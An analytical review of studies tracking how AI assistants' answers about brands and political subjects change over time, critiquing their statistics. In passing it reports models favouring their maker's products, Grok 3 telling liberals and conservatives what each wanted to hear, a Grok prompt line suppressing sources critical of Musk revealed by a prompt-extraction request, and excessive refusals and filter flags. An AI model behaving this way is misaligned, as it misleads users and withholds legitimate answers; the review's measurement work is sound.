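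Ranqo has ChatGPT search the web only once a week for each brand, which could also produce a falling line. Suppose ChatGPT names Arden in 60% of answers with search and 30% without, and it searches on days 1 and 8 of a 14-day series. A line fitted to these figures falls by 0.8 percentage points per run, although neither rate has changed. Adding a 15th day, with a third search, would make the slope zero. If searching made ChatGPT less likely to name the brand, the same 14-day schedule would produce a rising line.

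This can't explain the decline on Perplexity, which searches for every prompt. But Perplexity's interval only just excludes zero, and Kumar tested five assistants without correcting for the number of tests.

Kumar acknowledges that changes to the prompts are a possible cause, and these could affect the results for every assistant. Ranqo's brands appeared in 23% of answers to broad discovery questions and 11% of answers to questions about a specific use. If a typical customer began with 20 discovery prompts and later added 20 use-case prompts, its mention rate would fall from 23% to 17% without any change in the assistants. Fitting the trend lines only to prompts that were present throughout would remove the problem.

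Ranqo repeats old values when queries fail, which tends to hide change. The four weaknesses do not all bias the slopes in the same direction, so the figures don't show whether there was a decline.

Kumar also reports that, over five weeks, ParallelDots rose from 37% to 62% of answers on Perplexity, fell from 45% to 20% on ChatGPT and stayed near 25% on Claude. All three assistants received the same prompts, so a change in the prompts is unlikely to explain the opposite movements. News about the company would also tend to move the results in the same direction, so the divergence suggests that something changed in at least one of the services. Kumar presents the case only as an illustration, which is right because among 102 brands a few will show large changes by chance.

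### Always, never and sometimes

Kumar calls brand mentions "near-binary". Of the combinations of prompt, assistant and brand with at least three runs, 77.5% gave the same result every time. The assistant always named the brand in 14.3% of combinations and never did in 63.2%.

Most of this stability comes from small brands that the assistants never mention. Among cells where the brand appeared at least once, it appeared every time in only 39%. Three runs are also too few to establish that an assistant never names a brand. If the true mention rate is 20%, the brand will be missing from all three answers about half the time. Ranqo's repeated values make cells look even more stable. The near-binary description may be accurate for a small company that no assistant has ever named, but it would be misleading for Arden, which appears in only some answers.

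Data from a second vendor, Aiso, support the same conclusion. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which Aiso published, studied 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to prompts that didn't name the brand, collected from June to September 2026 for 75 Aiso projects. It used each brand's past record on a prompt to predict whether the next answer would name the brand. In the latest 30% of the data, the past record was better for answers that named the brand than for answers that didn't in 94% of comparisons for GPT and 92% for Gemini.

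Past results are therefore a good guide to future ones, but much of this accuracy presumably comes from distinguishing well-known brands from obscure ones. A model could do that well and still miss a fall in Arden's mention rate from 60% to 50%. Tannenbaum also compared GPT's answers to the same prompt when only some of them cited a brand's own website. The brand's mention rate was 40 percentage points higher in the answers with the citation. This doesn't show that the citation caused the mention, because recommending a company could also lead an assistant to link to its website.

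Kumar reports that sentiment in Ranqo's data flipped in 45.5% of cells, compared with 6.8% for mentions, and concludes that sentiment is 6.7 times noisier, but the two figures are based on different definitions of flipping. A mention counts as flipping when the brand appears in 30 to 70% of a cell's runs. Sentiment counts as flipping when a cell with at least three mentions has both a positive and a negative label, so one negative label among 30 is enough. If any variation counted as flipping for mentions too, they would have flipped in 22.5% of all cells, or 61% of the cells where the brand ever appeared.

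Labelling errors could account for the whole sentiment figure. Suppose every answer is favourable but Ranqo's scorer wrongly labels 2% of mentions as negative. A cell with 30 mentions then has a 45% chance of containing at least one negative label. Kumar found no cell in which every mention was negative, which is consistent with labelling errors but also with real criticism that appears in only some answers. Until Ranqo separates labelling errors from real criticism, the figure cannot establish that the assistants' opinions of these brands change from day to day.

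### The company named first

BusySeed's *Does the Company AI Recommends First Stay the Same?* tracks a narrower measure, the first company named in each answer, over 15 weeks. BusySeed, a marketing agency that sells this kind of measurement and help with improving the results, put 160 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each week from 27 April to 3 August 2026. The first company named differed from the one in the previous observation in 3,328 of 5,905 comparisons, or 56.4%. The rate was 49.1% for Claude, 58.9% for ChatGPT and 61.2% for Gemini.

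BusySeed collected one answer to each prompt per assistant each week, so chance contributes to every comparison. If *q₁*, *q₂* and so on are the shares of answers in which each company comes first, the probability that two answers begin with different companies is:

P(different) = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …)

Suppose Arden comes first in 60% of answers, Bexley in 25% and Corrin in 15%, and that these shares never change. The formula gives 1 − (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225), or about 56%. So a market with a clear and permanent leader would produce BusySeed's headline figure.

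BusySeed's questions may or may not resemble this example. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues repeated questions within minutes, the first item differed 32% of the time. Subtracting that from 56% would leave 24 percentage points for real change, but the subtraction isn't reliable because only a fifth of their questions were about products.

A test by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggests that answers to shopping questions vary more. The university researchers repeated their 117 product questions, typically after about two hours. The products in two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for Google's AI Overviews. These figures are lower bounds, because the software counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. They also compare whole lists of products rather than the first company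 named. Still, if so much changes within hours, chance could plausibly account for most or all of BusySeed's 56.4%.

In 85 of BusySeed's 480 series, or 18%, the same company came first every week. This is also compatible with chance. In the experiment by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, 26% of cells had the same first item in all 50 runs, while others varied widely. A mix of questions with predictable and unpredictable answers would produce both the BusySeed series in which the leader never changed and the high average rate of change across all its series.

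BusySeed acknowledges that it did not repeat prompts within a week and so can't distinguish random variation from real change. But its published data allow a partial test. If all the variation is random, answers twelve weeks apart should name the same company first as often as answers one week apart. If the companies' positions are drifting, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Shuffling the weeks within each series would show whether any fall is larger than chance would produce.

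BusySeed also states that it held the model version fixed, which would rule out model updates as a cause. But its methodology page lists the version as "rankxa-warehouse" for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That can't be the name of all three models and may refer to the database that stored the answers. Any of the models could therefore have changed during the 15 weeks.

BusySeed sensibly advises waiting for two or three more weekly readings before believing a drop, but that may not be enough. A company that comes first in 60% of answers will miss first place three weeks in a row about 6% of the time. If all 160 prompts had such a leader, about ten leaders would seem to have lost their place in any three-week period.

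### Ninety days of questions about home internet

Chen and Koudas (2026) present stronger evidence of drift in *What Drives AI Citations?*, though it concerns web pages more than brands. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, they sent 651 questions about US home internet to the APIs of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with web search on. They divided the period into six two-week windows and counted how often each assistant cited each page.

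Some pages of a website get more citations than others. Within a single window, 63 to 67% of this variation was repeatable, and the rest was chance. Chen and Koudas found that two different windows had much less in common than this, although they should have had about as much if the assistants' preferences had stayed the same.

| Assistant | Shared with a window two weeks later | Shared with a window ten weeks later |
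| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The steady fall shows that the choice of pages changed over the summer. Perplexity's figures are the least reliable because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

The order of brands was steadier than the choice of pages. When answers to the same question named the same two internet providers, the same one came first 78 to 81% of the time. This figure covers all 90 days, so it reflects both random variation and drift. If a pair's order had reversed completely halfway through, its figure would have been close to 50%, so such reversals can't have been common.

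To find out why the pages changed, Chen and Koudas sent the questions to the same ChatGPT and Gemini models again and recorded the searches. ChatGPT generated about four new search queries for each answer. Between two runs on the same day, the queries had a Jaccard similarity of only 2.7%, and the cited pages had a Jaccard similarity of 15%. Every page that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results, so the citations change when the searches and their results change. Brand mentions depend less on search. When ChatGPT mentioned a provider that the question hadn't named, none of the cited pages named that provider in 46% of cases. ChatGPT could apparently recall the large providers from its training, and that knowledge changes only when the model does.

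Chen and Koudas ran the same study on small companies, using 55 questions about business software for architecture and engineering firms. ChatGPT's model had little information about these vendors. Without web search, the models' repeated rankings of them agreed poorly, and search made the rankings more consistent. Changes in search results are therefore more likely to affect a small vendor's chart, while a well-known company has more reason to watch for a new model. Turning search on and off, as Ranqo does, also affects large and small brands differently.

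Chen and Koudas work at the University of Toronto and have released their data and code. They are not entirely independent of the market they study, because they operate the monitoring platform that collected the answers, and the questions were written for an internet provider and a software vendor that use it. They used small models through APIs, including GPT-5.4 nano, so the rate of drift may differ on the ChatGPT website.

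### Negative statements about brands

There is less evidence on tone. *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a study by BrightEdge, a search-optimization company. BrightEdge analysed hundreds of millions of prompts about clothing, electronics and education. It classed 2.3% of responses in Google's AI Overviews and 1.6% of ChatGPT's responses as negative about a brand. ChatGPT was more negative than AI Overviews when users asked for a choice between two products.

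The 44% in the headline is the relative difference between the two rates, and the absolute difference is 0.7 percentage points. Neither figure shows whether the difference matters. A Google spokesperson called it negligible and the methodology flawed, while BrightEdge's chief executive argued that small percentages add up across hundreds of millions of results. The article estimates that AI Overviews would give about 23,000 negative responses per million queries.

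With so many prompts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but scoring errors could plausibly explain it. If both services were negative in 1.5% of responses, and the scorer wrongly marked another 0.1% of ChatGPT's responses and 0.8% of Google's as negative, the result would be exactly the published figures. Checking a few thousand responses by hand would help, but running more prompts would not, because the scorer would make the same mistakes on them. The ranking also reversed on product comparisons, so the overall ranking depends on the mix of questions. Both rates are averages, so they don't show whether either service was becoming more critical.

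### Seer's check of its own facts

Whether a statement is positive or negative doesn't show whether it is true, so some companies compare the answers with a list of facts. The marketing agency Seer Interactive did this for itself in *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, after noticing that assistants often mentioned high turnover among its account managers. It traced the claim to one client review from 2018.

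Between 1 May and 9 June 2026, Seer collected 28,123 answers from six AI services to 1,562 prompts. It judged 66% of them accurate and 2.8% inaccurate, and classed the remaining 31.2% as "no answer". Of the answers it rated accurate or inaccurate, 95.9% were accurate. AI Overviews had the highest rate of inaccurate answers, at 5.7%. Claude had the lowest, at 1.1%, but it also had the highest rate of "no answer", at 46.3%.

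The "no answer" category seems to mix refusals with ordinary omissions. It includes 80% of the answers to comparative prompts. In Seer's example, an AI assistant was asked about marketing agencies based in Philadelphia and gave a long list that didn't include Seer. That list fully answers the question, though it counts against Seer's mention rate. The title's claim that AI "declined" to answer 31% of the time is therefore misleading.

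Seer Interactive also wrote the list of facts and decided which answers matched it. It defines an accurate answer as one that fully supports the "desired brand attribute", which is a marketing goal as well as a standard of truth. An office's opening date is easy to check, but an agency isn't a neutral judge of whether its own turnover is high. Seer also sells help with correcting AI answers of this kind.

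For someone planning a monitor, the most useful result is that three errors account for roughly half of all the inaccurate answers. Answers referred to a closed San Diego office 223 times, to services Seer doesn't offer 109 times, and to a wrong number of employees 85 times. Errors like these tend to come from a particular outdated page. Correcting that page would barely change the overall accuracy rate, but a monitor that counts each false claim separately can show whether the claim disappears afterward.

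Seer describes its collection as daily, but 28,123 answers come to about three per prompt on each service, so it can't have asked most of the prompts every day. The study also doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, because Seer reports only averages for the whole period.

### What assistants recommend when their own maker competes

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories between 30 September and 10 October 2026. In the AI assistant category, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models recommended it in 15%. This preference for their own maker's product didn't extend beyond AI products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

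Parikh works at Cornell Tech and reports no commercial interest, but used Claude, one of the assistants studied, to help run the study and draft the paper. Using Claude is unlikely to have caused the large gap in a simple count of names. The assistants were asked for one-word replies through an API, so the figures may not match what people see in a chat app.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers told models either their real name or a rival's. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to the candidate or software that matched the name they had been told. Changing the name an assistant is given in its system prompt could therefore change what it recommends, even if the model and the web stay the same.

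The wording of the question can change which brand a model gives. When Parikh asked for the name of a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike, but when the question asked for a recommendation, it was Brooks. In 26 of the 42 categories, the most common choice when models first made recommendations and then had to pick one differed from the brand they most often gave when simply asked to name one. If a monitor replaced "name" with "recommend" halfway through a series, it would show a sharp drop for Nike caused only by the new wording.

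Neither study repeats its questions over time, so neither can show whether models are becoming more or less inclined to favour their makers. A monitor could test this by asking models from many companies the same question every week. If Claude's reputation improved, its share of the answers should rise across all the models, but if Anthropic's models became more partial to Claude, the gap between its share in their answers and in other models' answers should widen.

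## Time series on politicians and political subjects

University researchers have produced most of the published time series on politics. Assistants refuse political questions more often than questions about products such as shoes, so anyone tracking political answers has to record descriptions, evaluations and refusals separately.

A description states facts, such as how a senator voted, while an evaluation judges the senator. Suppose a monitor requests an evaluation by asking an assistant 100 times each month which of two candidates is more honest. In May the assistant names the first candidate 30 times and the second 20 times, and declines 50 times. In June the figures are 15, 20 and 65. The first candidate's share of the answers that name someone has fallen from 60% to 43%, although the assistant names the second candidate no more often than before.

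Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion questions in 2023, so any average of its opinions after that was based on only about a fifth of the questions.

### Twelve models during the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed twelve models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some of which added an instruction or a detail about the user. This produced more than 12,000 prompts and, according to MIT CSAIL, over 16 million responses. The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

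All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out before July 2024, so the results describe older systems. Eight had no web access. Perplexity's model searched the web itself, and the team built the other three by connecting existing models to Google search. The team collected all the answers through APIs, because the chat websites limited the number of questions and made it hard to switch off personalization.

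The team separated questions whose answers could change in a week of campaigning, such as those about the controversies surrounding Kamala Harris, from questions whose answers the campaign shouldn't affect, such as those about her upbringing. If the answers to both kinds of question change on the same day, the service has probably changed. The models without web access provide another check, because campaign news can't reach them unless their provider updates them.

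To compare so many open-ended answers, software converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The team then measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to the same question:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It shows that an answer changed, but not whether the answer became more favorable to Harris or just had its sentences reordered.

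The measure would also miss a model's permanent switch from one answer to another if it happened halfway through the study, around 17 September. Both answers would be equally far from the average, so the chart would show no step. Measuring the distance from the answers of the first two weeks would avoid this.

### Four abrupt steps

Cen and colleagues found gradual drift, irregular day-to-day variation and several abrupt steps.

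| Date in 2024 | What changed | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | several Claude and GPT models, on predictions and exit polls but not the election process | unknown |
| 24 September | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly on questions the campaign could affect | unknown |
| 2 October | GPT-4o | OpenAI moved the alias from its May snapshot to its August one |
| 11–12 October | GPT-4o with search | more answers broke off before the end |

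The step on 2 October is the best evidence that the method works, because it coincides with a known update and appears only in GPT-4o. The step in mid-October may come from the study's design. To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and around that date more answers from GPT-4o with search were incomplete.

The step on 3 September is harder to explain, because Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals and are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day by coincidence. The team had also requested Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the names of fixed snapshots. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to the campaign.

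A change in the team's own software seems at least as likely. Results for GPT-4o with search, which ran through separate software, shifted with the real update on 2 October but not on 3 September. The study's Perplexity queries also switched to a different model on 3 September, so someone may have edited the querying system that day. An edit to some of the questions would explain why only certain categories changed. The dataset is public, so other researchers can check for such an edit.

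Most of the changes in wording were slight. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted Harris's favourability and added that the figure reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". The second description is gentler, but a single pair of answers proves little. Even at temperature zero, the models' answers varied from day to day for reasons the team couldn't identify. Some of this variation could be due to the effect of server load on rounding, which Thinking Machines described a year later.

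### How the models compared the candidates

The team also used 27 phrases such as "trustworthy", "divisive" and "compassionate" to ask which candidate best fit each description. Many of the models avoided giving an evaluation. Another model, GPT-4o mini, read each answer and scored how strongly it pointed to Donald Trump, Harris, Joe Biden, someone else or nobody.

Trump scored high for "divisive", "charismatic", "temperamental" and "corrupt", and Harris for "compassionate" and "honorable". Biden scored higher than both for "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled". Harris and Trump scored about the same for "competent", "trustworthy" and "weak". The scores are averages across models and prompt versions, including versions in which the user claimed to be a Democrat or a Republican.

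For every trait, more than 40% of the total score went to "other" or "unsure". The team treats this share as a rough refusal rate, because an answer that named a fourth politician would also count as a refusal. The rate was higher for "weak" and "incompetent" than for "popular" and "divisive". The published candidate scores leave out "other" and "unsure", so they reflect less than 60% of the total score for each trait.

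The Democrats nominated Harris on 5 August. After that date, Biden's score fell for every trait except "incompetent". Harris gained most of what Biden lost on "likable" and "charismatic", while Trump gained most of what he lost on "competent" and "trustworthy".

Trump's trustworthiness score can rise even if the models' answers become no more favourable to him, because the three candidates' scores always add up to 100. When one falls, another has to rise. Suppose the answers link trustworthiness to Biden with a strength of 0.4 and to Harris and Trump with 0.2 each. The scores are then 50, 25 and 25. If Biden's strength drops to 0.2, all three score 33, so Trump gains eight points while his own strength stays at 0.2.

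The nomination may not have caused the change either. Eight of the 11 models in this comparison had no web access and couldn't have learned of it. The period after 5 August also includes all four steps in the table. Cen and colleagues rightly say that the comparison isn't a causal analysis. Their dataset also contains answers to a question asking for the ten adjectives most commonly associated with each candidate. Those answers would be better for tracking descriptions, because one politician can gain without another losing.

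### A small move to the right

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. The team asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks, basing the questions on real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved somewhat to the right, often when a provider released a new version. They also became more hedged over time. The abstract describes the shift as small overall and larger for some topics and models, but gives no effect size.

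The hedging alone could produce the rightward shift. Suppose a left-leaning answer scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a right-leaning one +1. If 30 of 100 answers lean left and 10 lean right, the average is −0.20. If half of each group then becomes neutral, the average moves right to −0.10, although left-leaning answers still outnumber right-leaning ones three to one. Whether this happened here depends on where the models started and how the study scored hedged answers. Separate figures for left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral answers would show which explanation is correct.

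Older comparisons also leave open whether models became more conservative or only more neutral. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with scales from −10 to 10, 100 times per scenario. On the economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 and GPT-4 −5.40. On the social scale, where negative scores are libertarian, they scored −6.07 and −4.73. *"Turning right"?* (2025) used more than 3,000 tests and also found that newer versions of ChatGPT had moved to the right, although they remained in the libertarian left quadrant. A left-leaning model that becomes more neutral moves to the right on such a scale even if it adopts no conservative positions.

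Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to what models say about actual policies. Timoneda cites a study by Barmettler (2026) in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Questions about actual regulations, like those in *Changing Tunes*, are therefore a better basis for a time series.

### Refusals to repeat Wikipedia

For AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues chose 421 topics, mostly from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and matched them with 3,121 Wikipedia pages. About every two weeks, their software sends the words "repeat after me", followed by the text of each page, to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and records whether each model refuses. It always uses the same version of each page, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

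Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of pages on subjects that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful content, flagged 2.4%. Most of those flags were for violence, and some were plainly excessive. For example, it flagged a passage about Biden's family that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

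Nearly all of the difference in refusal rates between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 comes from refusals that the models attributed to the length of the text. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less.

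GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its "extraordinary length and complexity", but it repeated longer pages on more than 380 occasions, so length may not have been the real reason. Since 15 August 2025, when a model cites length when refusing a page, AI Watchman has shortened the page and tried again. This change tends to lower the refusal rate, so results from before and after that date aren't fully comparable.

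The software recognizes refusals by phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the team collected from each model's first round of answers. If a model later words its refusals differently, the chart will show fewer of them even when the model refuses just as often. The published rates also leave out answers in which a model seems to comply but drops or replaces part of the text.

A model may refuse to repeat a page but still discuss its subject. GPT-5, for example, wouldn't repeat the article on ethnic stereotypes but offered a neutral summary. AI Watchman is therefore best at detecting that something about a model has changed. It can't measure how often people fail to get an answer about Israel or abortion.

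### Whether news events explain the refusals

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while Gaza ceasefire negotiations were in the news, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication on 3 September. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policies under outside pressure, but say this is speculation.

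These percentages are based on only about ten pages per topic. The rise for Israel means that GPT-4.1 refused roughly six pages instead of two, and the software sends each page only once per round. If four pages changed to refusals and none changed the other way, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. The team also noticed this topic among 421, which makes a chance result more likely.

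The evidence on abortion is better because the team repeated some of the prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" in 88 runs and failed to repeat it properly in the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. GPT-4.1 probably did change, because if it had always had an 88% chance of refusing "Abortion", the chance of no refusals in the two earlier rounds would have been only about 1 in 70.

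The reruns also show that a single run can miss refusals. GPT-4.1 refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 reruns, although AI Watchman's regular rounds had recorded no refusal.

Even a real change in refusals doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to Texas. A round takes about ten days, and AI Watchman dates every answer to the end of its round, so an answer dated 2 September may come from late August. The reasons given in GPT-5's refusals were medical instructions and dosages, which would also fit a general change to its safety training. The rise in refusals about Israel appeared only in GPT-4.1, not in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint. If OpenAI had been worried about public criticism, it would presumably have started with GPT-5, the newer model.

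The coincidence in timing is weak evidence, because Israel and abortion are in the news almost every week. A stronger test would list votes and court rulings in advance, then compare refusals in the weeks when they occur with refusals in other weeks. It would also include pages on other medicines. If OpenAI had tightened its rules on medical instructions, refusals should have risen for those pages too, while a response to the Texas bill should have affected only abortion.

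By August 2026, Metaxa and Engler wrote only that refusals about Israel "may have substantially increased". They still consider such changes possible signs of internal policy decisions, which is reasonable if the aim is to decide what to investigate next.

A later study of refusals also couldn't identify a cause. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticize governments that restrict free expression. It found that some widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were less willing. The board, which Meta funds, couldn't tell whether the pattern came from biased training data or from companies' concerns about legal risk, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Because the study is a single evaluation, it can't show whether the models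 are becoming more cautious.

### Two versions of Grok

Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that an average can hide a change in which users get an answer. Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same scripted conversations about abortion, 50 for each political identity. In each conversation, the user presses twice for an answer. In the table, 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 10 is the most supportive of legal abortion.

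| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0, from only two answers | 0.8 |
| All users, counting each refusal as 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Grok 3 told liberals and conservatives what each group wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for liberals, a change that hardly shows in the last row.

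The versions also differed in which users they gave a position to. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies until the user pressed a second time. It then gave one to 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Grok 4.3 gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position straight away. After users pressed a second time, it gave one to 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong conservatives.

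Timoneda concludes that Grok became more conservative. Its answers to liberals did, but its average answer to moderate conservatives moved towards the centre. The averages are also hard to compare because each includes only users who got an answer, and the two versions answered different users. A single model, GPT-5.5, scored all the replies in this comparison. The February conversations used the same scripts as the preregistered study but were not part of it.

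The experiment shows that Grok's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show why. Timoneda notes that the change matches Musk's public statements. The change could equally be a side effect of training for some other purpose.

### Matched questions about public figures

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found Grok 4.3 less even-handed than an earlier Grok model. The researchers asked models to argue for and against matched people and ideas, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, or socialism and capitalism. Another model then compared the two answers for signs of uneven treatment, such as extra caveats or moralizing on one side.

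The sentiment consistency score measures whether the tone and framing are equally favourable in both answers. The helpfulness consistency score is the average helpfulness of all the answers, each scored separately, so despite its name it doesn't compare the two answers. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, as would a model that half-helps both.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
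| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, API only | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the website's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The fall in Grok's sentiment score is probably too large for the choice of judge to explain, although that choice does affect scores. When Phan and colleagues had four different models judge Grok 4.3, its sentiment score ranged from 24% to 32%. The same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 38% when GPT-5.5 judged them and 27% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Grok 4.1 Fast may also be a smaller or cheaper model than Grok 4.3, in which case the two scores don't show how one product changed over time.

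Equal treatment of named people is hard to define. Trump has been president and Sanders hasn't, so a fair account of one needn't be as long or as critical as a fair account of the other. This matters less in a time series, because it compares the same pair each time, but news about either person can still change what a fair answer would contain. Arguments written on request also differ from ordinary descriptions, so a model might criticize Obama and Reagan equally harshly when asked to, but describe one more warmly when someone just asks about them.

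Phan and colleagues also measured how a small model, Qwen3-14B, implicitly values 64 public figures, by making it choose between outcomes that affect different people. On average, its valuation of a figure differed from its valuation of itself by a factor of about 35. After the model was trained on about 1,000 prompts to make its political answers more balanced, the factor was about 15. The training included prompts about political figures but not these choices. A provider that adjusts a model's tone could therefore unintentionally change how it rates people.

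Few published series follow such ratings of individuals over time. Vasilyev collected daily scores for a month, but for presidents' actions rather than the presidents themselves. Metaxa and Engler report that models tend to share the ideology of their developers, and that this varies by region and language. To find out whether that is changing, a monitor could ask models from several countries to describe the same politicians every month, then have one fixed scorer rate all the descriptions.

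### Asking an old model again

Researchers sometimes try to reconstruct a time series by questioning old models today, as Phan and colleagues did with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The advantage is that every model gets the same questions and the same judge. This approach can show how the models differ, but not what people read when those models were new.

The two rows for Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the system prompt alone can change the results. When Phan and colleagues added the public system prompt from Claude's website, sentiment consistency rose by about 12 points and helpfulness fell by about 12, while the average hardly changed. Someone who later questions this model through the API will get more helpful but less balanced answers than visitors to the website would have received.

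Past web search results can't be reconstructed either. If someone connected GPT-4o to Google today and asked it who was likely to win the 2024 election, it would find pages reporting the result. Without search, it would answer from its training data alone, as the eight models without web access did in the study by Cen and colleagues.

Filters are sometimes easier to date. Earlier researchers had saved outputs from OpenAI's moderation endpoint in July 2024. Dai and colleagues sent the same texts to the older version that OpenAI still offered and got matching results. Only with those saved outputs could Dai and colleagues treat the older version's output as a record of July 2024.

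Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, so they can compare it with Grok 4.3 only by using the conversations that Timoneda saved in February.

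## Cases in which the cause of a changed answer is known

Timoneda showed that Grok's answers on abortion changed between February and July 2026, but not why. In a few other cases the cause is known, because the company admitted it or published its instructions to the assistant, or because an experimenter made the change on purpose. Researchers can use these cases to check which patterns in a chart point to which cause.

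### Grok's instruction to ignore critics of Musk

In February 2025, someone asked Grok who spreads the most disinformation on X, Elon Musk's social network, and told it to print its instructions. The printout included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", eWeek reported. A model's account of its instructions can be false, so the printout alone was weak evidence. But on 23 February, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction had been added, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

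In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports Babuschkin's account that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. When questioned by Fortune, Nolan's magazine, Grok said that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

The line applied to Grok's sources, so a monitor would have found the clearest sign of it in the links. Articles accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation would have disappeared from Grok's citations while staying online and in other assistants' answers. The share of answers that named Musk might have fallen less, because the model could still produce the accusations from its training. A monitor using the API would probably have seen no change, because the line was in the chat product's instructions.

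xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before. Someone comparing Grok's answers from early February with those from 22 February would therefore have measured a new model and a new instruction together. The answers after the reversal help to separate the two, because the model stayed and the instruction went. On a weekly chart, the whole episode could have been a single odd point, or it could have fallen between two readings.

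### Grok's prompts in the summer of 2025

On 14 May 2025, another unauthorized edit led Grok to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI then posted its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, still lists prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok account that replies to people on X.

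Because xAI's system prompts for Grok have been published, outsiders can test how they affect its answers, which nobody could do with ChatGPT. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The third is an answer Grok gave on X, as described by the radio station WUSF (2025).

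| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: can't say "without neutral statistics" | 6 July: the left, by number of incidents |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | misinformation and disinformation | low fertility rates |

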